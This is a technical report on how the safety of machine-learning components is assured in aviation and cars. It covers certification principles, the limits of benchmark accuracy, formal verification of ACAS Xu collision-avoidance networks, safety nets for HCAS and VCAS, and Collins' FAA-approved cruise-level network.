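# Assuring the safety of machine-learning components since 2020: which research has produced usable evidence

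## What assurance of a learned component must show, and the research agenda of 2020

Assurance means using argument and evidence to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices have assured ordinary software for decades. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from written rules. Examples include a neural network that finds pedestrians in a camera image and one that identifies a runway from the air. Since about 2020, engineers and regulators have looked for evidence that would justify using such components in safety-critical jobs, where a failure could injure or kill people.

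Assuring a learned component requires usable evidence, meaning evidence that an assessor can rely on when deciding whether to approve the component. A good test result is not enough by itself. Many studies of machine learning and safety fall short of this standard, for reasons that stem from how hand-written software is approved.

### How conventional software gets approved

The rules differ by industry. Avionics developers work to DO-178C, carmakers to ISO 26262, and IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general. Working at the University of York, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, found the same few ideas under all of them. There are four, plus one that cuts across the rest, hence the name "4+1":

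1. Developers define safety requirements that address what the software could contribute to hazards of the whole system.
2. The intent of those requirements survives as developers break them down into detail.
3. The software satisfies the requirements.
4. Developers identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software, including behaviour that no requirement foresaw.

The extra principle is that confidence in all this must match the software's contribution to system risk.

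The accidents that Hawkins and colleagues collected suggest that these are less obvious than they sound. In 1993 a Lufthansa A320 failed to stop on a wet runway at Warsaw, and two of the 70 people aboard died. The top-level requirement, never to deploy the spoilers or thrust reversers in the air, was sound. To establish that the aircraft was on the ground, the software required more than 12 tons on each main landing gear or, for the spoilers only, wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down banked, with its weight on one side, and the loaded wheel slid over the water without spinning up, so neither condition held. The software met its specification, but the specification did not capture what the top-level requirement meant by "on the ground".

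In 2005, unforeseen software behaviour led the autopilot of a Boeing 777 out of Perth to act on false data. One accelerometer had failed four years earlier, and the software correctly ignored it. But a restart cleared the record of the fault, so when the back-up accelerometer also failed, the software went back to using the first one. Hawkins and colleagues note that hazard analysis for unforeseen software behaviour is the kind the standards discuss least.

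Matching confidence to risk can also mean requiring less evidence. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one. Because the two fail independently, the computerised system needs less evidence than it would alone. The Boeing 777's primary flight computer has no such backup, so its developers had to supply triple redundancy and mathematical proofs.

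Aviation turns this into a scale. An applicant starts with a functional hazard assessment, working out what happens if each aircraft function stops or goes wrong, and puts every failure condition into one of five severity classes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows each class a maximum probability per flight hour, averaged over the life of the whole fleet, and gives the figures in *AC 25.1309-1B*, an advisory circular for large aeroplanes. Severity also determines the design assurance level (DAL), the level of rigour that developers must meet. The counts of DO-178C objectives in the last column come from a tool vendor's page, Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*.

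| DAL | Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less | 69 |
| C | Major | Much heavier crew workload, possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | 62 |
| D | Minor | Slightly heavier workload, discomfort | about 10⁻³ or less | 26 |
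| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience | no requirement | 0 |

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the billionth in the top row from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all systems together. If about 100 failure conditions could each cause a fatal accident, dividing that goal equally among them gives each a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

These rates apply to failure conditions of the aircraft, not to its software, and nobody tests a program for a billion hours. Where a system has too many states for exhaustive testing, the FAA accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. For software that usually means following DO-178C, which the FAA's *AC 20-115D* recognises as a means of compliance, a method that a regulator accepts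 for showing that an applicant meets a requirement. The developer should satisfy every objective for the software's level. Among other things, developers trace each step of refinement back to the original requirements and safety analyses. Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, drawing on NASA's experience, explains that for the most critical software, tests must also drive every decision in the code, and every condition inside a decision, to each possible outcome. This work produces a record that people looked for errors with the appropriate rigour and corrected those they found, but it does not produce a failure rate for the code.

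Developers in rail, defence and nuclear power often give the assessor a safety case. This is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context, together with the argument's evidence and assumptions. *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) structures such arguments around the 4+1 principles. A safety case can accommodate unfamiliar kinds of evidence more easily than a list of objectives can, which is part of its appeal for machine learning.

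### Where a pedestrian detector breaks the chain

Suppose a car has a camera, a neural network that marks the pedestrians in each image, and a brake controller that acts on the marks. The first steps are ordinary safety engineering. The developers can easily state the hazard, which is that the network misses someone and the car does not brake. They can just as easily state the top requirement, which is that the network must report every pedestrian in the car's path early enough for the car to stop. They also define an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system should work, such as city streets by day, dry or in rain, at up to 50 km/h.

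Someone must then describe what a pedestrian looks like, precisely enough to check the network against the description. Goodloe calls such a requirement an "actionable specification". In its textbook form, a specification requires that if a condition ψ holds before the system runs, a second condition φ holds when it finishes. Anyone who can write φ down also knows what would count as wrong behaviour. But Goodloe asks what the specification of a hummingbird would be for a bird classifier. Pedestrians are no easier to specify, since the description must include a man carrying a wardrobe but exclude a life-size photograph on the side of a bus.

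Developers instead have labelled images, which serve as the specification. The Warsaw problem recurs here in a worse form. If the images contain hardly any wheelchairs, the network may miss people in wheelchairs, and reviewers have no written requirement in which to find the fault.

Engineers also can't trace an individual weight to a requirement, because training adjusts a very large number of weights together until the network's answers fit the labels. Test coverage reveals almost nothing either, because a network's code is mostly multiplication and addition with little branching, so a handful of images can exercise nearly all of it. Researchers have tried counting activated neurons instead, but Goodloe considers high neuron coverage easy to achieve and not very meaningful.

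Learned components also always retain some errors. Programmers can usually remove a dangerous bug once it is found in conventional software, but a detector goes into service with a known miss rate, and retraining it to fix one kind of miss may cause another. This is a problem for a scheme like aviation's, which assigns failure rates to hardware and relies on rigorous development to limit design mistakes. A trained model fits neither category well because its mistakes are in its design but occur at a rate, as hardware failures do.

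Exact properties of networks do exist. The favourite is local robustness:

∀x. ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ N(x) = N(x₀)

The formula requires the network N to give the same answer for an image x₀ and for any version of it changed by at most δ. Automated tools can check this, which Goodloe gives as one reason for the property's popularity. But the formula does not require N(x₀) to be correct, so a detector that consistently reports an empty road where a child is standing satisfies it.

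### Why good benchmark accuracy is not usable evidence

A developer without a specification can still report a score on a test set. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) compares the best image classifier's score of 97.0 per cent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, and concludes that machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap.

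The comparison is loose because it sets an error rate per photograph against an aviation rate per flight hour. As a rough conversion, a camera that takes 10 images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so an error rate of 3 per cent gives 1,080 wrong answers an hour. Most might do no harm, because the network detects the missed person in the next image. But a network with the same benchmark score could miss someone because of dark clothing at dusk, and it would then probably go on missing that person until the car arrives.

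The score has other weaknesses as evidence. It is an average over a collected set of images, which may not be representative of the conditions the component will meet in use or how often it will meet them. It gives the same weight to missing a child in the car's lane as to missing an adult on the far pavement. A network can also score well by learning the wrong skill. For example, a detector that has in effect learned to recognise zebra crossings will do well on photographs in which people mostly stand on them. The National Academies committee adds that the statistical assumptions behind current learned components discount rare events, which take up most of a safety assessor's time.

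Accuracy counts as safety evidence only when someone can also show that the test set represents the ODD, which errors lead to harm, and how much error the rest of the system can absorb. The committee expected engineers to rely on the last of these, building systems that reach the required failure rate even though the learned parts do not. For example, if a camera and a lidar (a laser range sensor) each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, together they miss one in a million, provided that their misses are independent. The FAA treats failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Camera and lidar misses can share a cause, since a child behind a parked van is hidden from both sensors.

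### The agenda of 2020 and 2021

It is hard to say how much research had gone into these problems by then, but Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021) tried to count it in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?* They suspected that engineers were putting machine learning into critical systems faster than anyone was checking the results. They searched 16 conferences and journals for 2015 to 2020 and found 140 relevant papers. Of these, 38 used machine learning in the design of safety-critical systems, 36 examined the safety of learned components, and 74 used machine learning as a tool for safety analysis, with a few papers in two groups.

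That looked like good news, but they did not believe it. They reasoned that researchers who build driving systems do not put "safety" in their titles, and added two conferences on intelligent vehicles and transport. One had published nothing on the safety of learned components in six years, and the other only a couple of papers. A count that depends this much on the choice of venues is weak evidence about the field as a whole. For cars, though, the imbalance was large, and work on the safety of learned components picked up across the original venues in 2020.

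SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for the aviation industry, formed a joint committee in 2019. In spring 2021 it released a Statement of Concerns under two numbers, AIR6988 for SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and ER-022 for EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021). EUROCAE describes it as a gap analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. According to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, it concluded that existing standards, some of which the two bodies had written themselves, are not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry would have to develop new means of compliance. An applicant with a learned component could therefore no longer expect to gain approval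 just by documenting compliance with DO-178C more carefully. SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers the committee's later project, a planned machine-learning standard.

Safety engineers outside aviation were more inclined to extend their existing methods. McCloskey, Allsopp and Carter (2019), in *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that Use Machine Learning*, proposed an argument that starts from hazards and rests on five principles. In February 2021 the consultancy Adelard delivered *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) to Dstl, the British defence laboratory. The templates covered safety requirements, hazard analysis and an architecture in which a safety monitor checks the learned component. The same month, the University of York released AMLAS, a method for assuring learned components.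 Its announcement, *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021), warned that nobody can assure a system containing such components without justified confidence in the machine learning itself. York researchers McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues later expressed the same general attitude in *The Safety of Autonomy*, writing that "Autonomy does not subvert existing safety processes", though engineers must supplement those processes where a learned component handles perception or decisions.

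Six directions run through the work of the period and the years after it:

- Formal verification promised proof where testing gives only samples. For a network f and a bounded set of inputs D, the tool shows that every x in D gives an output y = f(x) for which a stated property φ(x, y) holds. Goodloe's assessment was that this works very well on small examples and that nobody had made it scale.
- Control of training data promised a substitute for the missing specification, in the form of requirements on the data. Aviation's version is learning assurance: planned actions to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements, generalises and is robust. A generalising model keeps its measured performance on new inputs from the same operating conditions; a robust one performs acceptably when inputs are noisy or unusual. The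 W-shaped process, which adds steps for data and training to the usual development sequence, belongs here.
- Run-time monitors promised safe use of a network that nobody can fully verify. A separate function checks inputs, outputs or the state of the system during operation and triggers a safe response. One target is the out-of-distribution input, an input unlike the data of training and testing. Monitors need specifications too. Goodloe points out that software can check whether an aircraft is inside its permitted area, but not whether a classifier was right about a Persian cat.
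- Structured safety arguments promised to combine partial evidence of several kinds and to put the assumptions where an assessor can attack them.
- Operational statistics promised a way around the opaque interior of the network: run the system, count the harm per mile or per hour, and compare.
- Managed updates promised that a manufacturer could keep improving a learned component after approval, within limits agreed with the regulator beforehand.

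Goodloe expected less of two other ideas. Explanations of a network's decisions can help developers debug it and investigators reconstruct an accident, but it was unclear what they would contribute to assurance before use. Licensing a machine like a pilot or driver is difficult because human licences rely on maturity and apprenticeship, which nobody knows how to test for in a network.

Goodloe's analysis implies that engineers should begin with functions for which they can write an actionable specification, such as aircraft collision avoidance, where conventional solutions supply the properties to check. For perception, the most promising approach available was topological data analysis, a branch of mathematics that looks for stable shapes in large data sets, but Goodloe acknowledged that this was basic research. This position is cautious, and its drawback is that it puts off perception,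 which is what most people want neural networks for.

### What was still missing at the end of 2024

The National Academies committee, whose study describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, took the opposite position. It accepts that the specification of a learned component is a set of training examples and asks for better examples, with developers stating how much data a component needs and along which dimensions the data must vary. This is more practical than waiting for a mathematical way to extract a specification. Its weakness, which the committee acknowledges, is that detecting novel inputs depends on the assumption that the training data cover every important way the world can vary, and nobody can check that assumption before deployment.

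Much of the rest of the National Academies committee's list of research gaps would have looked familiar in 2021. The study's summary lists ten key gaps, including tools for specifying data, public data sets that record how severe each possible harm is, methods of representing and calibrating a model's uncertainty, and metrics and guardrails for particular tasks and operating scenarios. The committee also found that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers still differ in methods, standards and culture, that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, and that guidance has progressed but new standards, regulations and test methods are still needed.

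It describes formal verification as "orders of magnitude behind" current perception models, because researchers measure the leading tools on collections of small images such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. It also objects that the usual proofs concern small changes to pixels, while a car has to cope with changes in the weather, and no simple formula over pixels describes rain.

The length of the committee's list of gaps proves little, because any committee asked to write a research agenda will find gaps. The content of the list is harder to dismiss, because the committee was not selling a method or defending an approval, and it identified the same problems with specifications and rare events that safety engineers had described years before.

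### Four outcomes for comparing the directions

A research gap and a regulator's decision are different things, and a component can win approval while the theory behind it is still patchy. The comparison of directions therefore turns on how far the evidence from each has got. There are four possible outcomes:

- Accepted in an approval: a regulator relied on the evidence when it let a particular product into service.
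- Adopted in a standard or rule: a standards body or regulator has written the method into a document that applicants can use.
- Shown on a realistic component: researchers produced the evidence for a component of the kind and size that somebody would deploy, under conditions close to real use.
- Shown on benchmarks only: the results concern public data sets or toy problems.

The scale was devised for this report and does not come from a regulator or standard. A research direction does not have to move through its steps in order. For example, a regulator can approve a single product before any standard exists. A standard can also be published before anyone has used it to gain approval. An approval means little without the level of risk it applies to, because evidence that satisfied an assessor at DAL D, where a failure slightly increases the crew's workload, may be far from sufficient at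 DAL A.

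## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving properties of a small network

Goodloe advises beginning with functions that engineers can specify exactly, and collision avoidance is one of them. Large commercial aircraft carry TCAS II, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its intended successor, ACAS X, selects its advice from a table. To build this table, the designers modelled encounters between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends on the current state, the action taken and chance. A computer then scored every possible piece of advice for every situation in the model, and in flight the system issues the advice with the best score. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, gives vertical advice, while ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns.

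The ACAS Xu table is too big to install on a current flight management computer, which has 512 MB of memory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), puts the raw output of the calculation at hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers thinned out the table by a factor of about 180, it takes up more than 2 GB.

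Neural networks can compress the ACAS Xu lookup table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early prototype in which 45 small networks, totalling less than 3 MB, replace the table. The system uses seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, two angles, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. Each network covers one combination of the last two quantities and takes the other five as inputs. It has 300 hidden neurons in six layers and scores five possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

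The compression loses some detail, so a network can give different advice from the table, and wrong advice could turn an aircraft towards the intruder. Developers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. A proof can rule out wrong advice in the situations between those samples, which simulations can't do.

### How a verifier works

To prove a property for a whole region of inputs, a verifier searches the region for an input that breaks it. If it can show that no such input exists, the property holds.

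The hidden neurons in the ACAS Xu prototype are ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive (the ReLU is "on") or 0 otherwise ("off"). For any fixed pattern of on and off ReLUs, the network is a linear function, which standard optimisation methods can check quickly. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, too many for any computer to check one by one.

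A network with two hidden neurons, based on an example from Katz and colleagues, is enough to show the method:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1.

1. The verifier works out bounds for each neuron. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This is too loose to prove the property, because it allows both neurons to reach 1 together, which can't happen when one receives x and the other −x.
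2. It splits the problem in two. If x is at least 0, the second neuron is off, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, the first neuron is off, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.
3. The two cases cover the whole region and the property holds in both, so the verifier has proved it.

If the property were y ≤ 0.5 instead, the first case would allow x = 0.8, which gives y = 0.8. This is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on this input.

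One split settled both neurons here, and practical verifiers depend on the same effect. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs settled all the others. Their tool, Reluplex, extends the simplex method for linear problems. It lets a neuron's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, then repairs them, and splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. The best current tools use graphics processors to compute bounds for many cases in parallel and split where the bounds are too loose. However, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every large network.

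### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the 300-neuron networks and used Reluplex to check them. The first required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when an intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft carrying the system. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. Two more properties required that, under specified conditions, a network never answer "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks on which Katz and colleagues tested them.

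The last six properties each concerned a single network. Reluplex proved four, timed out on one, and for the other found an input on which the network's advice was inconsistent with the table. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it.

The second property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may keep advising it even when the intruder is far away. The developers decided that this was acceptable and left the networks unchanged. The mistake was in the property, which a verifier cannot detect because it checks only whether the networks satisfy the property they are given. If they had satisfied this one, the proof would have looked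 as good as any other.

These ten properties later became a standard test for verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 combinations of property and network, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The property was proved in 139 cases, and the tools found counterexamples in the other 47. Some of the gain in speed since 2017 comes from hardware, but speed is no longer the obstacle for networks of this size.

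Each proof holds for every input in its region, which no number of simulations can guarantee, but the ten properties leave most of the networks' behaviour unexamined. The properties also concern single pieces of advice, but an aircraft receives a series of them while both aircraft keep moving. Katz and colleagues did not establish whether following the advice would avoid a collision.

### From single advisories to whole encounters

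Closed-loop reachability analysis addresses that question by following a whole set of encounters at once. Suppose an intruder is between 5,000 and 5,200 feet ahead, and the distance between the aircraft shrinks by 400 feet per second. One second later, if neither turns, the distance is between 4,600 and 4,800 feet. If the network advises a weak left turn in one part of the initial set and a strong left turn in another, the analysis must follow both turns and keep both resulting sets. It repeats this process until the aircraft have passed each other. If none of the sets touches the collision zone, no encounter that begins in the initial set ends in a collision, provided the aircraft move as the model assumes.

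Exact sets quickly become unwieldy, so many tools compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain the true one. Newcomb and Ochoa describe several such methods in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*. Checking the larger set can't miss a collision, but it can produce a false alarm, and the excess can build up as the encounter goes on.

Much of this work concerns HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. Both are simplified open-source systems modelled on early ACAS X prototypes. According to Christensen and colleagues, Julian and Kochenderfer proved in 2019 that versions of these systems avoid collisions in closed loop. The simplification limits how far such a proof applies to real traffic, because HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots (about 1,013 feet per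 second). Christensen and colleagues also cite a 2023 comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance, in which no tool was both complete (able to settle every question put to it) and scalable. Their more basic objection is that researchers have used these methods only to prove selected properties, never to show that a network agrees with the entire table.

### Safety nets: keep the network and store its mistakes

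A safety net guarantees that the system's advice agrees with the table even if the network is mediocre. Before deployment, the developers compare the network with the table and store the correct advice wherever the two disagree. In flight, a check module returns the stored advice if there is an entry for the current situation, and otherwise uses the network's output. The safety net only looks up errors that the developers already know about, whereas a run-time monitor has to judge during operation whether something is wrong.

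The first study of the idea, published by Damour and colleagues in 2021, used formal verification to find the errors. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the team divided a reduced version of the ACAS Xu input space into 304,000 three-dimensional boxes, with edges at the values in the table. For each box, the team first used a fast tool, DeepPoly, to try to prove that the network could give only advice consistent with the table. They passed undecided boxes to Reluplex and another solver, and stored the table's answer for any box that remained unproved. The two best designs agreed with the table on 95.4 and 95.8 per cent of the boxes, which leaves roughly 13,000 to 14,000 to store. The proofs covered only one pair of aircraft speeds and a time of zero to the closest point of approach.

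Christensen and colleagues used a simpler method for HCAS and VCAS. They ran each network at every point of the table's grid and stored each input for which it gave the wrong advice. They also trained and tested the networks on the whole table. This was acceptable because the table contains every input the networks will ever receive, so they do not need to generalise to others. In most machine learning, testing on the training data would be a serious error because it hides poor generalisation.

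The size of the result follows from a short formula:

total size = network bytes + (disagreeing entries × bytes per entry)

VCAS has nine networks, each covering 4,053,465 grid points, or about 36.5 million in total. The networks match the table at 97.77 per cent of these points on average, which leaves about 814,000 entries to store. At roughly 280 bytes each, these entries take about 217 MiB. With 1.44 MiB for the networks, the total is about 219 MiB, close to the 222.83 MiB that Christensen and colleagues measured. Nearly all of the memory is therefore used to store the 2 per cent of entries that the networks get wrong. A more compact format would need 17 bytes per entry, for a total of about 15 MiB by the same formula, though Christensen and colleagues estimate 20 MiB.

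The HCAS networks match the table at 99.65 per cent of the grid points, and the whole system takes 4.76 MiB. Christensen and colleagues compare the sizes of HCAS and VCAS with the 4 GiB or more that a pure table version of ACAS X would need, and find HCAS about 860 times smaller and VCAS about 18 times smaller.

That comparison makes the method look better than it should, because HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems than ACAS X. HCAS has only 2.15 million grid points. Since the safety net rounds every input to a grid point and returns only the advice, a list with one byte per grid point would do the same job in about 2 MiB, without a neural network. The equivalent list for VCAS would take about 35 MiB, which is less than a sixth of the size of the published safety net but larger than the compact version.

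Compression becomes worthwhile for the full systems, but nobody has shown that a safety net would fit in the flight computer's memory. Christensen and colleagues estimate that one partition of the full ACAS Xu table, the share that a single network would handle, has about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 for HCAS. They estimate 130 million for ACAS Xa, compared with about 4 million for VCAS. If networks for the full ACAS Xu still disagreed with the table on 0.35 per cent of states, each partition would need 4.2 million stored entries. At 13 bytes each, the compact size for HCAS, 40 such partitions would take about 2.2 GB, more than four times the flight computer's memory. The real error rate could be higher or lower. Christensen and colleagues present their figures as a demonstration of the method, not as a size estimate for a certified ACAS X.

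### What lies between the grid points

The two safety-net studies provide different guarantees. A proof over a box covers every real-valued input inside it, including inputs missing from the table. A check at grid points covers only those points, so Christensen and colleagues make the system first round each measurement to the nearest grid point, which ensures that the network receives only inputs that have been checked.

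HCAS has a grid point every 9 degrees of bearing, so rounding to the nearest point can misplace an intruder by up to 4.5 degrees, or nearly 400 feet to one side at a distance of 5,000 feet. The original table-based systems interpolate between neighbouring entries instead of rounding. The guarantee of 100 per cent correct advice applies only to the rounded situation, so a developer would still have to show that the rounding is safe. Christensen and colleagues leave the extension to continuous regions for later work.

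A grid check accounts for rounding errors in computer arithmetic, which are a weak point of most formal proofs. Many verifiers reason about real numbers, but processors use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. If the program then subtracts 100,000,000, it gets 0, although it would have got 1 by subtracting first. Errors in a neural network are usually much smaller than this, but when two pieces of advice have almost equal scores, they can make the network in the aircraft choose differently from the network in the proof. A grid check runs the actual program, so its results already include rounding errors. Those results apply to the aircraft only if the avionics processor computes exactly as the test computer did.

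Reluplex itself used floating-point arithmetic, because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error and restarted from the original equations when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results. Nine years later, in the 2026 edition of the competition, the organisers still had no general solution. They ran every claimed counterexample in one fixed software environment, and Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases could come out differently in another. The gap is not inevitable, since at least one entrant, PyRAT, accounts for floating-point error when it runs on an ordinary processor. But an assessor would have to ask which arithmetic a given proof applies to.

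The assessor would also have to trust the verifier, which is a complicated program. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such answer among more than 3,000. Another tool had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, and its developers had produced it in two months with an AI coding tool. That record is impressive, but it doesn't show that the program is free of bugs. It would be safer if each verifier wrote out its proof in a form that a small, separate program could check. Katz and colleagues proposed this in 2017, and Ladner and colleagues still list it as a longer-term goal for the competition.

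Neither study reports that a regulator has accepted this evidence for an aircraft. Christensen and colleagues argue that safety nets would satisfy several learning-assurance objectives of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), including a numerical bound on how well a model generalises. The argument is sound for the discretised system, where the generalisation gap is zero, but it is the developers' own reading of a guidance document. Wrong advice from a collision avoidance system could be catastrophic, but according to the same paper, researchers have fitted learned components into conventional aviation processes only up to DAL C.

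### How far the proofs reach for images

A camera network has thousands of inputs, while an ACAS Xu network has five. Researchers also can't write a camera-network equivalent of the ACAS Xu property "never output 'clear of conflict' when the intruder is directly ahead", because nobody can define "a pedestrian ahead" in pixel values. For camera networks, they therefore mostly prove local robustness, meaning that small changes to a given image don't change the output.

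Katz and colleagues had used Reluplex to check whether disturbing an input could change the advice of one ACAS Xu network, at five arbitrary inputs. For three of them, Reluplex proved that no disturbance up to the largest size tested could change the advice. For the other two, it found disturbances half that size that changed it. They also defined a global version, which requires similar outputs for any two similar inputs anywhere in the input space. Checking the global version requires two copies of the network side by side, and they managed it only for small networks.

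Verification of image networks has improved since then. Eight teams entered the competition in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven entered in 2026. One 2026 test used two networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters that sort small photographs into 100 classes. The best tool settled 160 of 200 cases within 100 seconds each. The test's designers had removed the images that a simple method could verify, so this result doesn't show what share of all images can be verified.

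Certified accuracy comes closer to that. It is the proportion of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no allowed change to the pixels alters the answer. Every pixel may shift at once, by up to a set number of brightness levels out of 255. Ladner and colleagues report certified accuracy for networks trained specifically to make such proofs easier.

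| Image collection | Allowed change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Proof attempts that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 levels | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 level | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Eight brightness levels are about 3 per cent of the range, a smaller change than a passing cloud might cause. To prove robustness to even that change, the developers accepted a network that misclassifies more than two in five undisturbed images. A larger network doesn't clearly help. For changes of two levels, a wider version raised accuracy on undisturbed images to 85.4 per cent, but its certified accuracy fell to 60.3 per cent. The verifier timed out on 14.3 per cent of the images, even with 1,000 seconds for each, so the wider network may be just as robust but harder to check.

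The competition also includes well-known networks, mostly in reduced versions. Its version of YOLO, a widely used object detector, has a much smaller core network than the original and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. The vision transformers have about 70,000 parameters and classify roughly 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. VGG16 is included at its full size of 138 million parameters, but with only 18 cases, some of which alter a single pixel.

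Some researchers have tried testing networks against physical changes instead of pixel changes. One test checks whether a network still recognises an indoor object after the camera moves by on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or rotates by 0.00025 degrees. This addresses the National Academies committee's complaint that pixel changes don't represent real conditions, but the movements are tiny compared with those of a moving car, which travels a hundredth of a millimetre in less than a microsecond.

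Newcomb and Ochoa's review of the wider literature reached a similar conclusion. They searched four digital libraries for work published between 2020 and mid-2025, screened 916 papers and kept 46. They found persistent difficulty scaling to large, complex models, little connection between verification and training, and limited real-world validation. Their search left out papers that don't explicitly mention formal methods or formal verification, so 46 probably undercounts the field. The competition results nevertheless support their conclusion about scale.

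More computing power would help with scale, but it wouldn't supply a specification. The ACAS X table gives the desired advice for every situation on its grid, so a computer can compare a network with it point by point and store the differences. The table could still be wrong about how to avoid a collision. Engineers have to test that separately, with simulations and flight trials, but they can do so without analyzing what happens inside a neural network.

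Estimating the remaining life of an aircraft part from sensor readings has the same advantage as collision avoidance. Engineers can say in advance how some changes in the readings should move the estimate, or what range it should fall in. The competition includes three networks from Collins Aerospace that make these estimates. Seven tools settled all 62 cases, even though the networks have 400 to 800 inputs each.

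No such table or rule exists for a pedestrian detector. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels, too many to label. A local robustness proof covers only one labelled image and those very similar to it, which leaves out almost everything a camera will see. A safety net can't be built either, because it would require a list of every image the detector gets wrong.

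## Cruise-level advice and runway signs: small networks under existing aviation rules

Collins Aerospace, an American avionics maker, took a simpler network than the collision-avoidance ones to the FAA. Its Recommended Cruise Level (RCL) function suggests the best cruising altitude for an aircraft. Collins replaced the conventional algorithm for this, which needs a lot of computing power, with a compact neural network. The function is at DAL D because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion.

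Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that Collins picked RCL because so little could go wrong. Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the company's own account. Another Collins engineer, Kyle Ford, told an industry panel that RCL offered pilots nothing new, that the aim was to test the certification path, and that the work with the FAA took more than a year (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

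### What Collins and the FAA agreed

The FAA handled RCL through its Issue Paper process, which it uses for questions that current guidance does not settle. In an Issue Paper, the FAA states the problem and its position, the applicant responds, and the two revise the document until they agree on what the applicant must show. The agreement applies only to that case.

Collins began with a white paper describing the network's architecture and ODD, the training data and how Collins had collected and curated them, and the training procedure, including tools and settings. The paper also gave test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the function's own criteria. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an approved Issue Paper, SP06883WI-Q. The Issue Paper applies to several Technical Standard Orders (TSOs), the FAA's minimum performance standards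 for types of aircraft equipment. The network was held to the usual rigour even though it was only a small part of a larger program.

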